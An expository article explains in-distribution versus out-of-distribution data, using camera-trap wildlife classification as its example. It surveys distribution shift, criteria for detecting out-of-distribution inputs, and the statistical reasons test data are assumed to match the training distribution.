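# In-distribution data and the assumption that test data share the training distribution

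## What does it mean for data to be in-distribution?

In machine learning, data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as a model's training data and are sampled in the same way. Data from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers usually test a model on in-distribution data before they release it, so the score they publish measures performance on that source and may be wrong for inputs from elsewhere. Engineers who monitor models in use often make the same distinction and treat in-distribution input as normal.

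Ecologists survey wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Sorting the photos by hand is slow, so ecologists train image classifiers, programs that name the species in a photo. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes 203,029 such photos from 323 cameras in several countries, as one of ten data sets for studying how models behave when the source of their data changes. Each photo has one of 182 labels. One label is "empty", because wind in the trees can also trigger a camera. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), up to 70% of the photos at a given location may not have been triggered by an animal. The classifier in *WILDS* learned from photos taken by 243 of the cameras.

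### Distributions, samples and risk

Write x for a photo and y for its correct label. A probability distribution P over pairs (x, y) fixes how often, in the long run, each combination of photo and label turns up. There are two useful ways to take it apart:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each photo occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the photo. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x|y) is what photos with that label look like. About 34% of the photos in the wildlife data are empty, 8% show an ocellated turkey and 6% show a great curassow, and these percentages are estimates of P(y).

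They are only estimates because people observe a finite sample of pairs drawn from P, not P itself. Counting how often each value appears in the sample works well enough for labels but not for photos. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explains that a table of counts gives probability zero to every value missing from the sample. Photos almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so such a table would give probability zero to nearly every photo that the cameras take tomorrow.

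To train the classifier, a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters until it does well on the training set. Doing well requires a loss, a number for how bad a prediction is, for instance 1 for the wrong species and 0 for the right one. The risk of a classifier f over P is its expected loss:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate over everything P could produce. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average loss over a sample estimates it. The training photos are the wrong sample to use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the finished model depends on which examples were in the training set, so its error there is a biased estimate. A classifier that had memorised its training photos would score perfectly on them.

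Developers therefore divide the collected examples at random into training, validation and test splits. They fit the model on the training split, use the validation split to choose between versions of it, and leave the test split untouched until the end. The average loss on the test split estimates R_P(f). Koh and colleagues had 8,154 test photos from the training cameras, and their classifier labelled 75.7% of them correctly. The standard error of that figure would be about half a percentage point if the photos were independent draws, but they are not quite independent.

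### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each one is a separate draw from a single fixed distribution. The probability of a whole data set is then the product of the probabilities of its members:

p(D) = P(x₁, y₁) · P(x₂, y₂) · … · P(xₙ, yₙ)

Cho gives the example of a bird classifier on a fixed camera in a forest. Which bird passed an hour ago has little bearing on which passes next, so independence is a fair assumption. It is a poor assumption for a program that trades on its own stock forecasts, since each trade affects what comes next. Even in the forest, the assumption can fail over longer periods. A rare bird on camera may attract poachers, who would change the bird population over the following months, and the observations would then be neither independent nor identically distributed.

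Camera traps break independence much sooner than that, because they fire in bursts. Several near-copies of one impala carry hardly more information than a single frame, and if a shuffle splits them between the training and test sets, the test partly measures memory. Koh and colleagues keep each burst within one split and take the test photos from different days than the training photos. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a stricter practice for a classifier of African mammals, in which each camera site goes entirely to training, validation or test.

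Exchangeability is a weaker condition that requires only that the joint distribution stay the same when the examples are reordered. Suppose someone picks one of the 323 cameras at random and then draws photos at random from that camera's archive. The photos are exchangeable because every order is equally probable. They are not independent, because if the first photo shows a particular clearing, the second will show it too.

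A random split makes training and test data exchangeable. If a fixed set of photos is shuffled, every way of dividing it into training and test sets is equally likely, however the photos were collected. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) similarly treats learning as drawing balls from an urn without replacement. It reworks a classical bound on a model's error to count the possible draws from a finite population, without assuming an underlying distribution. The resulting guarantee applies to that population, so it covers a photo taken next year only if there is reason to count that photo as a member.

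### Three things called the training distribution

The phrase "training distribution" does not distinguish between a set of files, the process that produced them, and the population that the data set's makers wanted to represent.

The files are 129,809 labelled photos. One can treat them as a distribution by giving each photo probability 1/129,809, and some theoretical work does something close to this. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) uses "train distribution" for the distribution that results from picking a random training point and running the trained classifier on it, and "source distribution" for the one the training points were drawn from.

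The process consists of these 243 cameras at their locations over a certain period, their triggers, and the people who labelled the photos. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture, the sum of q_d · P_d over the training cameras, where P_d is camera d's own distribution and q_d is its share of the data. The shares are very uneven. Across the whole data set, the number of photos per location ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

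The population is wider still and includes photos from camera traps that ecologists have yet to put up, because the classifier is being built to label those photos. For a long time, researchers wanted classifiers that would work on this population but tested them on a narrower one. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that most earlier systems had used the same camera locations for training and testing.

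Koh and colleagues tested a classifier on new days at the training cameras and on 48 cameras absent from training. Its macro F1 score was 47.0 out of 100 at the training cameras and 31.0 at the new ones. For each species, this score combines the share of its photos that the classifier finds with how often the classifier is right when it names that species. It then averages over species, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the metric. It also depends on the data. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that Schneider and colleagues' best network for Canadian wildlife dropped from 95.6% accuracy at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. A more recent test found higher accuracy in unseen places. In 2026, Fergus tested a regional model on 31,131 photos from three countries that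 had contributed no training data and found 90.1% species accuracy.

Koh and colleagues label the 48 new cameras out-of-distribution (OOD), but whether they are depends on how we describe the process that produced the data. If the process is to keep photographing with the same 243 training cameras, a new camera is OOD. If the process is to pick a camera location at random and then photograph there, a new camera is in-distribution (ID), and the classifier has only had a small sample to learn from. Both descriptions fit the same data, since Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training and test at random, so all of them come from the same population. The second description probably explains the result better, because the training set has many photos but only 243 backgrounds.

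Images from a fixed camera can still change in distribution over time. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) covers 546 camera traps in chronological order and finds pronounced changes, from one interval to the next, in both the species present and the backgrounds. A description of the process that produces the images therefore has to specify a period as well as a place.

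Höltgen and Williamson argue that data about people, at least, have no true distribution, and that speaking of one hides a choice of population. To show this, they trained one model to predict income from 2017 US census data and another of the same kind on data from 2014 to 2017, then compared their predictions for people surveyed in 2018. In the four largest states, for well-tuned models, the predictions differed by at least 10% for around one person in ten. Overall accuracy was almost the same, so someone who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the choice of population.

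They do accept the idea of a data-generating distribution as a useful idealisation in very stable settings such as gambling devices. A camera in a forest is less stable than a roulette wheel, but arguably stable enough for the idealisation to be useful. Researchers who rely on the idea tend to admit that it is vague. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), on a widely used set of small images, assumes a "true" distribution, acknowledges that it usually lacks a precise definition, and approximates it by repeating the original collection procedure. This suggests a workable reading of P as the process that produces the data, described in enough detail that someone could run it again.

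### The definition, and what it leaves out

Data are usually called in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution P as the training set. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, define in-distribution learning as the case where the training and evaluation data share one distribution. They treat it as a special case of a more general problem in which the training and evaluation data need not be related. Usage has changed little since then. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, report that people commonly call evaluation data ID when the data are consistent with the training distribution.

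Whether data are in-distribution depends on how they were produced, not on how they look. Suppose a spider builds a web across the lens of one of the 243 cameras, and the camera takes a photo that is just a grey smear. The photo is in-distribution if such things occasionally happen to those cameras, however odd it looks beside the others. Then suppose an ecologist hangs a new camera fifty metres away and gets a clear photo of an impala on the same grass. If P is the distribution of photos from the original cameras, the new photo is out-of-distribution, even though nobody could tell by looking at it.

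For this reason, the term suits a source of data better than a single item. We can ask how a batch of photos was produced and compare its frequencies with those of the training set. A thousand photos with 340 empty frames fit the wildlife data well, while a thousand with 700 would need explaining. A single photo has no frequencies to compare. P could have produced it, but so could many other distributions, and we cannot tell from the pixels which one did. Calling a single input in-distribution therefore requires a further criterion.

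### Kinds of distribution shift

Let Q be the deployment distribution, the distribution of the photos the classifier receives in use and their correct labels. Distribution shift is any difference between P(x, y) and Q(x, y), as *Shift Happens* (2021) also defines it. The standard types of shift correspond to the factors in the two ways of factoring P.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to label stays the same, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). For example, a dry season turns the green backgrounds yellow, but an impala in front of yellow grass still has the label "impala". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For wildlife, that would be a less pure case of covariate shift, because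 different animals come out after dark.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the appearance of each class does not, so Q(y) ≠ P(y) while Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Suppose turkeys fall from 8% of the photos to 2%, while curassows stay at 6%, and the classifier gives a blurred photo a probability of 0.5 for each species. Those probabilities were right under P but are wrong under Q. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem lets us correct the probabilities by multiplying each one by the new frequency over the old one, then rescaling them to sum to 1. Turkey gets 0.5 × 2/8 = 0.125 and curassow gets 0.5 × 6/6 = 0.5, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The correction fails for a species missing from the training set, because its old frequency is zero. Koh and colleagues removed photos of such species from their test sets, but a camera trap in use may still photograph them.

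Concept shift is a change in the rule that relates labels to inputs, so that Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x) while Q(x) = P(x). In the wildlife data, some ecologists label every frame of a burst with the animal that triggered it, even frames the animal has already left, while others label frame by frame. If the first group labeled the training data and the second group then took over, identical photos would have different correct answers. Usage varies, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out a popular taxonomy in which concept shift also includes a change in how each class looks while the class frequencies stay the same, as when a species grows its winter coat.

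These types of shift can overlap. If the species in every photo could be identified with certainty, a change in species frequencies would alter P(x) but not P(y|x), so it would be both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the ambiguity by requiring that covariate shift also change P(x|y).

Several of these things usually change together between two real cameras. Koh and colleagues list illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequencies of the animals. The correct label for a given photo can also depend on the place, since a blurred spotted cat may well be an ocelot in Central America but not in Kenya, where ocelots don't live in the wild. SpeciesNet, a global classifier in Fergus's comparison, filters its answers by the camera's country.

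## Can a single input be in-distribution?

Many distributions could have produced the same photo, so a single photo can be classed as in-distribution only by some further criterion. Anyone screening photos before they reach the classifier needs such a criterion because they have to judge each photo separately.

### Testing one input

Statisticians would treat the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that x came from P. The alternative is that x came from some Q in a set 𝒬 of other distributions, of which the real deployment distribution may be one:

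H₀: x ~ P, against H₁: x ~ Q for some Q in 𝒬

A detector gives x a numerical score φ(x) and flags x as out-of-distribution when the score falls below a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of inputs from P that it flags, and the power is the share from Q. Raising the threshold raises both. Researchers usually summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve of power against false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a random input from P scores higher than a random input from Q, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

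Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no score works against every alternative. For practically any score φ, even one computed from perfect knowledge of P, some Q differs from P yet gives an AUC of exactly 0.5.

The proof constructs such a Q. Many inputs share any given score, since φ reduces each image to one number. Q produces each score exactly as often as P does, but changes the relative probabilities of inputs that share a score. Q therefore differs from P, but the scores have the same distribution under both, so every threshold flags the same share of inputs from each.

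Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. P is a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and the score is the log-density log p(x), which depends only on distance from the origin. One alternative to P reflects every point in the upper left and lower right quadrants across the horizontal axis, leaving half the plane empty. Another moves every point onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin. A scatter plot would show either change, but the scores stay the same. A rule that flagged equal coordinates would catch every point on the diagonal and almost never flag a point from P, but it would miss all the reflected points.

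Detectors can still work well against the alternatives that matter in practice. But an AUC describes one pair of distributions, P and whichever Q someone tested, and a ranking of detectors may change with the choice of Q. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the proof to show that two alternatives can differ from P and from each other while all three give the same distribution of scores. That matters if the right response depends on what went wrong. An ecologist, for example, would clean a dirty lens but collect new labels for a new species. In their experiments, common detectors were good at separating CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, from other kinds of images, but the same scores were much worse for identifying which kind of unfamiliar image had come in.

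### Support

The support of P is, roughly, the set of inputs that P can produce. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the density p(x) is positive for every input from P and zero for every input from Q, so a detector with access to p could classify every input correctly by checking whether it is in the support. No detector can sort photos without error when P and Q both give them positive probability.

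Nobody can observe the whole support, because the training photos are only some of the images P can produce. The support may also be too large to be useful. If electronic noise can push any pixel to any value, however rarely, every possible image belongs to the support and no image is out-of-distribution.

Theorists get around this by assuming more about the distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that a detector can be learned when, for example, a fixed minimum distance separates the two supports, or when the supports merely don't overlap and the densities on one side vary smoothly. These assumptions are hard to check for real images. Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photos don't overlap, but they call the assumption untestable.

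### Density

A less demanding idea is to call x in-distribution when its density p(x), the probability per unit of volume at x, exceeds some threshold. Engineers can estimate this density with a deep generative model, a neural network that learns a distribution from examples and can then produce new ones. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) describes the intuition that a low p(x) seems to indicate little training data around x, so the classifier should be unsure there.

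The intuition fails in high dimensions, where samples can lie far from the point of highest density. In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a sample from the mean is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the mean, and nearly all lie between 29 and 34. The density at distance r is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is about e⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10²¹⁷ times higher at the mean than at a typical sample. Samples still almost never fall near the mean, because that region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 31.6, where a sample is most likely to land.

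Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, so it is the most in-distribution image by the density criterion, yet no sample ever resembles it.

Zhang and Wischik show that the same thing can happen in one dimension. Let P be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The log density under P is on average 0.5 below its peak for samples from P, but only 0.005 below for samples from Q. Samples from Q therefore tend to get higher densities, even though the model of P is exactly right. They conclude that density is a reasonable test for outliers, meaning inputs that would be rare under P, but that inputs from another distribution need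 not be outliers.

Another weakness is that densities depend on how we measure the input. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the software stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.5 at y = 1. A dark pixel stored as 0.01 now has ten times the density of the brightest pixel, although the camera and the scene are the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that the support doesn't have this problem, since an input with zero density still has zero density after any such change of units.

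Generative models for images also failed in practice. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned a higher likelihood (its estimate of the density) to SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers, than to its own training images. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of clothes, did the same with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.097 for one such model, PixelCNN++, which means that a random image of clothing scored higher than a random digit only about one time in ten.

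### The typical set

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that these models were behaving like the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian. They proposed to replace high density with typical density. The average of −log p(x) over samples from P is the entropy of P, written H. An input belongs to the typical set if its own value is close to that average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this simplifies to ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the mean. The typical set is then a thin shell of radius √d that contains the samples but not the grey image at the centre.

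The typicality test applies this to a batch of M inputs, where M can be 1. It estimates H by averaging −log p over the training set, averages −log p over the batch, and takes the difference. To set the threshold, it repeatedly draws batches of the same size from held-out validation data and measures how large the difference gets for ordinary inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test detected several of the image sets on which a density threshold had failed, but that its success on the same pair of data sets varied drastically with the generative model.

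The test cannot detect inputs from Q when the typical set of Q lies inside that of P. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, consider an input with 31.6 in its first coordinate and 0 in the other 999. It passes the test because it lies on the shell, but an engineer who saw it would suspect a broken sensor. Nothing about P alone justifies that suspicion, since the input has the same density as an ordinary sample. The engineer is suspicious because they have an alternative in mind, in which a fault pushes the whole signal into one channel.

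Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If each of 100 digits is independently 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, typical sequences have about 75 ones, so the sequence of 100 ones is outside the typical set. But that sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences with the 100 ones would make the set slightly more probable without making it larger, but the replaced sequence would then be out-of-distribution for no good reason.

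They also doubt that typicality explains the failures on images. It could do so only if house numbers had high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, which would mean that the process behind CIFAR-10 could produce them. Perfect detection would then be impossible, and a bad model of P could beat a perfect one at detection. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating one trained Glow model as P and fitting another to 40,000 images generated by the first. Although the second model was an imperfect fit to P, it separated P's images from photos of celebrities with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density.

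Their own explanation is estimation error. Suppose that P spreads its probability evenly over a million images and Q over 10,000 others. If a model trained on P gives 1% of its probability to Q's images and the rest to P's, evenly within each set, each of Q's images gets a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each of P's only 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model therefore ranks every image from Q above every image from P. Yet 99% of the images it generates are from P, and the average log-likelihood of held-out data is only about 0.01 lower than under P itself. If Q has only 100 images, 0.01% of the probability is enough. This could well apply to images of house numbers, which are smooth, because there are far fewer possible smooth images than textured ones.

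Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of clothes while lowering that of digits. The AUC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothes barely changed, from −1550 to −1562. The network was therefore capable of a much better estimate than ordinary training had found. However, the experiment used digits in training, so it doesn't show that the same improvement is possible without knowing Q beforehand.

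The success of the typicality test doesn't settle the dispute, because the test would also catch images that a model wrongly gives likelihoods far above the training average, whatever the true density is. Estimation error seems the better explanation for house numbers and digits, since it is hard to believe that collecting more photos of frogs and trucks would ever yield a house number. But better models would not fix the density criterion in general, because it fails in the Gaussian example even though the density there is exact.

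### Likelihood ratios

Zhang and Wischik instead argue from the same failures that detection always compares two distributions, so the score should too. The natural choice is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), or how many times as likely x is under Q as under P. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that flags the inputs with the highest ratios is at least as likely to detect an input from that Q as any other test with the same false positive rate.

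In the one-dimensional example, where P has a standard deviation of 1 and Q has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio exceeds 1 when x is within about 0.22 of zero. Flagging inputs in that range catches 97% of those from Q but also flags 17% of those from P. Some error is unavoidable because the two distributions overlap. The rule fails to flag nearly all inputs from an alternative distribution centred on 5.

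The ratio also shows how to take account of the rate at which unfamiliar inputs arrive. If a fraction α of inputs comes from Q, the probability that x is one of them is

α · q(x) / (α · q(x) + (1 − α) · p(x))

Suppose 1% of photos come from cameras with a dirty lens, and one photo is 50 times more probable under the distribution of dirty-lens photos than under P. The probability that its lens was dirty is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about one in three.

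Engineers rarely know q. Zhang and Wischik interpret many existing methods as ratio tests that use a stand-in for it. A density threshold corresponds to a constant q, which treats every image as equally probable under the alternative. Some methods use a second model as the stand-in, trained either on a large and varied collection of images or on altered copies of the training images that keep the background and lose the object. Another method uses file size. If a compression program shrinks x to L(x) bits, the stand-in is proportional to 2^(−L(x)). Smooth images compress well, so this stand-in gives them a high probability, which offsets the high likelihoods that generative models tend to give them. Zhang and Wischik also interpret scores from a classifier's predicted labels as ratio tests, though they know of no work on what the implied alternative looks like.

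The two papers agree on this point. Zhang and colleagues also say that a likelihood ratio is optimal against the alternative distribution it assumes but has less power against others, so the usefulness of a stand-in for that alternative depends on how closely it resembles the data the system will encounter.

### The convex hull

Engineers often say that a model is safe while it interpolates between its training examples and risky once it extrapolates beyond them. Interpolating can be defined precisely as staying inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. For a single measurement such as temperature, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the training data.

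Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data when there are more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. In their statement of it, as the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 0 if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points and to 1 if there are more. For d = 100, that threshold is about 10¹³ points.

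Even that figure is too low. The probability that a new point falls inside the hull equals the hull's share of the ball's volume. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) reports a proof by Pivovarov that the number of points needed to fill a significant share of a ball grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) gives the same result. Exponentially many points suffice for a cube, so the number needed depends on the shape of the distribution. The correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, since no image data set has close to 10¹³ examples.

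They also tested real images. In one experiment, they computed 512 numbers from each image, using either a random linear projection or a neural network already trained to classify photos. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. ImageNet, the largest of the three data sets, contributed a million training photos.

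| Percentage of test images inside the hull (Balestriero and colleagues) | Projection, 10 | Projection, 20 | Projection, 30 | Network, 10 | Network, 20 | Network, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 | 12 | 0 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 41 | 15 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 | 48 | 22 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

These are ordinary test images from the same data sets, so they are in-distribution by the usual definition. But the hull criterion excludes most of them even when each image is represented by only 30 numbers.

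The 1,000-dimensional Gaussian helps explain why. A new sample lies 31.6 from the mean, while 10,000 training samples typically reach only about 4 in that sample's direction. The new sample is therefore far outside the hull, even though it came from P. The hull does contain the mean, which is unlike anything P produces. With photos, the hull also contains a double exposure of any two training photos, since it is their average.

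Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion by measuring in a smaller space learned from the network's activity. He studied MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose last hidden layer had 128 units, and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on that layer's activity. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images fell inside the hull of the training images in that space.

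The two findings are compatible because the compression can follow a curve. If training points sit at both ends of an arc and a new point sits halfway along it, the new point is between the others along the arc but not on the straight line that joins them. Whether an input falls inside the hull therefore depends on the space used to compute the hull. Neither paper recommends hull membership as a guide to accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relationship between the two, whereas closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better.

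### Closeness in feature space

That finding supports a distance-based criterion, under which x is in-distribution if it is close enough to the training data. Distance between raw inputs is a poor choice in high dimensions. Two samples from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian are typically √2000 ≈ 44.7 apart, but each is only about 31.6 from the mean. The grey image is therefore closer to the training examples than they are to one another.

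Most detectors of this type measure distance between features instead, which are the numbers that a hidden layer of a neural network computes from the input. Some use the distance to the nearest training examples. Others use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features z are from the average μ of a class, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

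Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 1, a value 5 away from the average is ordinary for the first but very unusual for the second. A detector flags x if its distance to the nearest class is too large.

Whether an input is close to the training data depends on which features the network has learned to compute. Jaziri and colleagues point out that a few black pixels may hardly affect the features, although they are plainly abnormal in the image. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes made to fool a classifier, look normal but produce very different features. If a wildlife classifier has learned to ignore backgrounds, a photo of an impala from a new camera will be close to the training photos of impalas. That is welcome if the classifier still names the animal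 correctly, but the change of camera goes undetected.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises the popular practice of training a classifier on in-distribution data and then examining its uncertainty or features. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. The network was trained only to separate cats from dogs, so it may not have learned features that separate both from airplanes. If the airplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently assign it to one of the two classes.

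### Known classes

A simpler criterion is that an input is in-distribution if its correct label is one of the training labels. By this standard, a photo of a species missing from the training set is out-of-distribution, however ordinary it looks. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) distinguishes such unseen categories from images that look different but keep their labels, such as photos with added corruption.

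The criterion matches a real limit of the classifier, which cannot name a species it has no label for. But it leaves out much else that can go wrong. The classifier in *WILDS* scored far worse on macro F1 at new cameras, even though Koh and colleagues had removed unknown species from the test photos, so every photo was in-distribution by this criterion. The criterion also cannot be applied directly while the system runs, because it requires the correct label, which is what the classifier has to predict.

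Researchers disagree about whether an input's meaning should determine if it is in-distribution. Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that it should. They question the common practice of treating any other data set as out-of-distribution, and say that the differences that matter in practice are differences in meaning within a specified context, such as recognising objects. Zhang and Wischik reply, in effect, that nobody has rigorously defined meaning, and that comparing two distributions is simpler. For a camera trap, Ahmed and Courville's approach seems more useful for detecting a new species than for detecting a dirty lens, which doesn't change the animal in front of it.

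### What a usable definition has to state

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard practice of defining OOD data as data from a different distribution. They worry that researchers will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. In the wildlife data, darkened copies of the training photos might count as transformed, photos from the 48 new cameras as related, photos of things absent from the training data as complement, and computer-generated photos as synthetic. A detector that works on one type may fail on the others.

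A usable definition of a single in-distribution input needs a reference distribution, the alternatives that matter and a criterion for telling them apart. An ecologist might take photos from the 243 training cameras in one year as the reference and photos taken through a dirty lens as the alternative. The criterion could be a likelihood ratio between a model of ordinary photos and a model of smeared ones, with a threshold that flags 1% of held-out photos from the training cameras.

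Under that definition, the impala photographed fifty metres away is in-distribution, even though its source is not. If the ecologist also wants to detect new cameras, she has to add them to the alternatives and accept that some photos could have come from either source. If she instead cares only whether the classifier names the impala correctly, she needs a criterion based on the model's errors rather than on the photo's source.

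## Why are test data assumed to come from the training distribution?

A test set gives a good estimate of a classifier's risk on P if its examples come from P. Most machine learning theory depends on the same assumption, which is also easy to satisfy, at least between training and test data.

### Estimating risk from a test set

Suppose a developer finishes training a classifier f and then draws n test examples independently from P. With the 0-or-1 loss, f misclassifies each example with probability R_P(f), by the definition of risk. Each loss therefore has expected value R_P(f), and so does their average, the test error. This makes the test error an unbiased estimate of the risk, neither too high nor too low on average over many test sets.

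The argument requires f to stay fixed while the test examples vary, so it doesn't apply to examples that shaped f in training.

A single test set can still be unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits how unlucky, for independent examples and any loss between 0 and 1:

Pr(|test error − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 test items this is √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

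The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the shape of P. Because it has to cover the worst case, its margin is often wider than necessary. For a classifier with 3% error on 10,000 items, the usual standard error is 0.17 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 0.33 points.

When test examples depend on each other, the estimate stays unbiased but its margin of error widens. For the 8,154 test photos from the training cameras in *WILDS*, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.5 points if the photos were independent. If they came in bursts of eight near-identical frames, there would be only about 1,000 independent draws, and the margin would be about 4.3 points.

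The margin also grows when a developer uses one test set to choose between classifiers. With k candidates, any of the k results could be misleading, so ln 40 becomes ln(40k). With 10,000 test items, the margin rises from 1.4 points for one classifier to 2.3 points for 1,000 candidates.

### The assumption in learning theory

Training also involves choosing between candidates, usually from an infinite set, based on their training error. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik sets out the conditions under which this works. He assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The goal is to find the candidate with the lowest risk, but risk cannot be computed without knowing the distribution, so the learning algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest training error. Vapnik calls this empirical risk minimisation.

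The candidate with the lowest training error may have that low error only by luck. To rule this out, the training error has to be close to the risk for every candidate at once, a condition called uniform convergence. Vapnik reports that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for this selection method to approach the lowest risk among the candidates as the amount of training data grows.

The amount of data needed depends on the capacity of the set of candidates. For problems with two labels, theorists measure capacity by the VC dimension h, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. Linear rules on d measurements have h = d + 1. In Vapnik's bound, with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate satisfies

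R_P(f) < training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n)

For a linear rule that uses 100 measurements and is trained on 100,000 examples, the added term is about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a million examples, it falls to about 3. A low training error on enough data therefore implies a low risk on P.

This guarantee is weaker than the one from a test set, since 100,000 training examples give a wider margin here than 10,000 test examples did above. If h is as large as n, the added term exceeds 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. Vapnik warns that when there are few examples relative to h, even zero training error does not guarantee a small error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes such bounds as valid but possibly loose for models that fit their training data exactly. Developers of large neural networks therefore rely mostly on held-out test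 data, which requires the same assumption about P.

Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) had earlier built the assumption into a definition of learning. In its basic model, a learner has to learn to recognise a concept, such as "elephant", from positive examples, which may follow any fixed probability distribution. Within a feasible amount of computing time, the learner has to produce a program that never accepts a non-instance and rarely rejects a real instance. For example, it might have to produce, with probability at least 99%, a program that misses at most 1% of instances. Researchers now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

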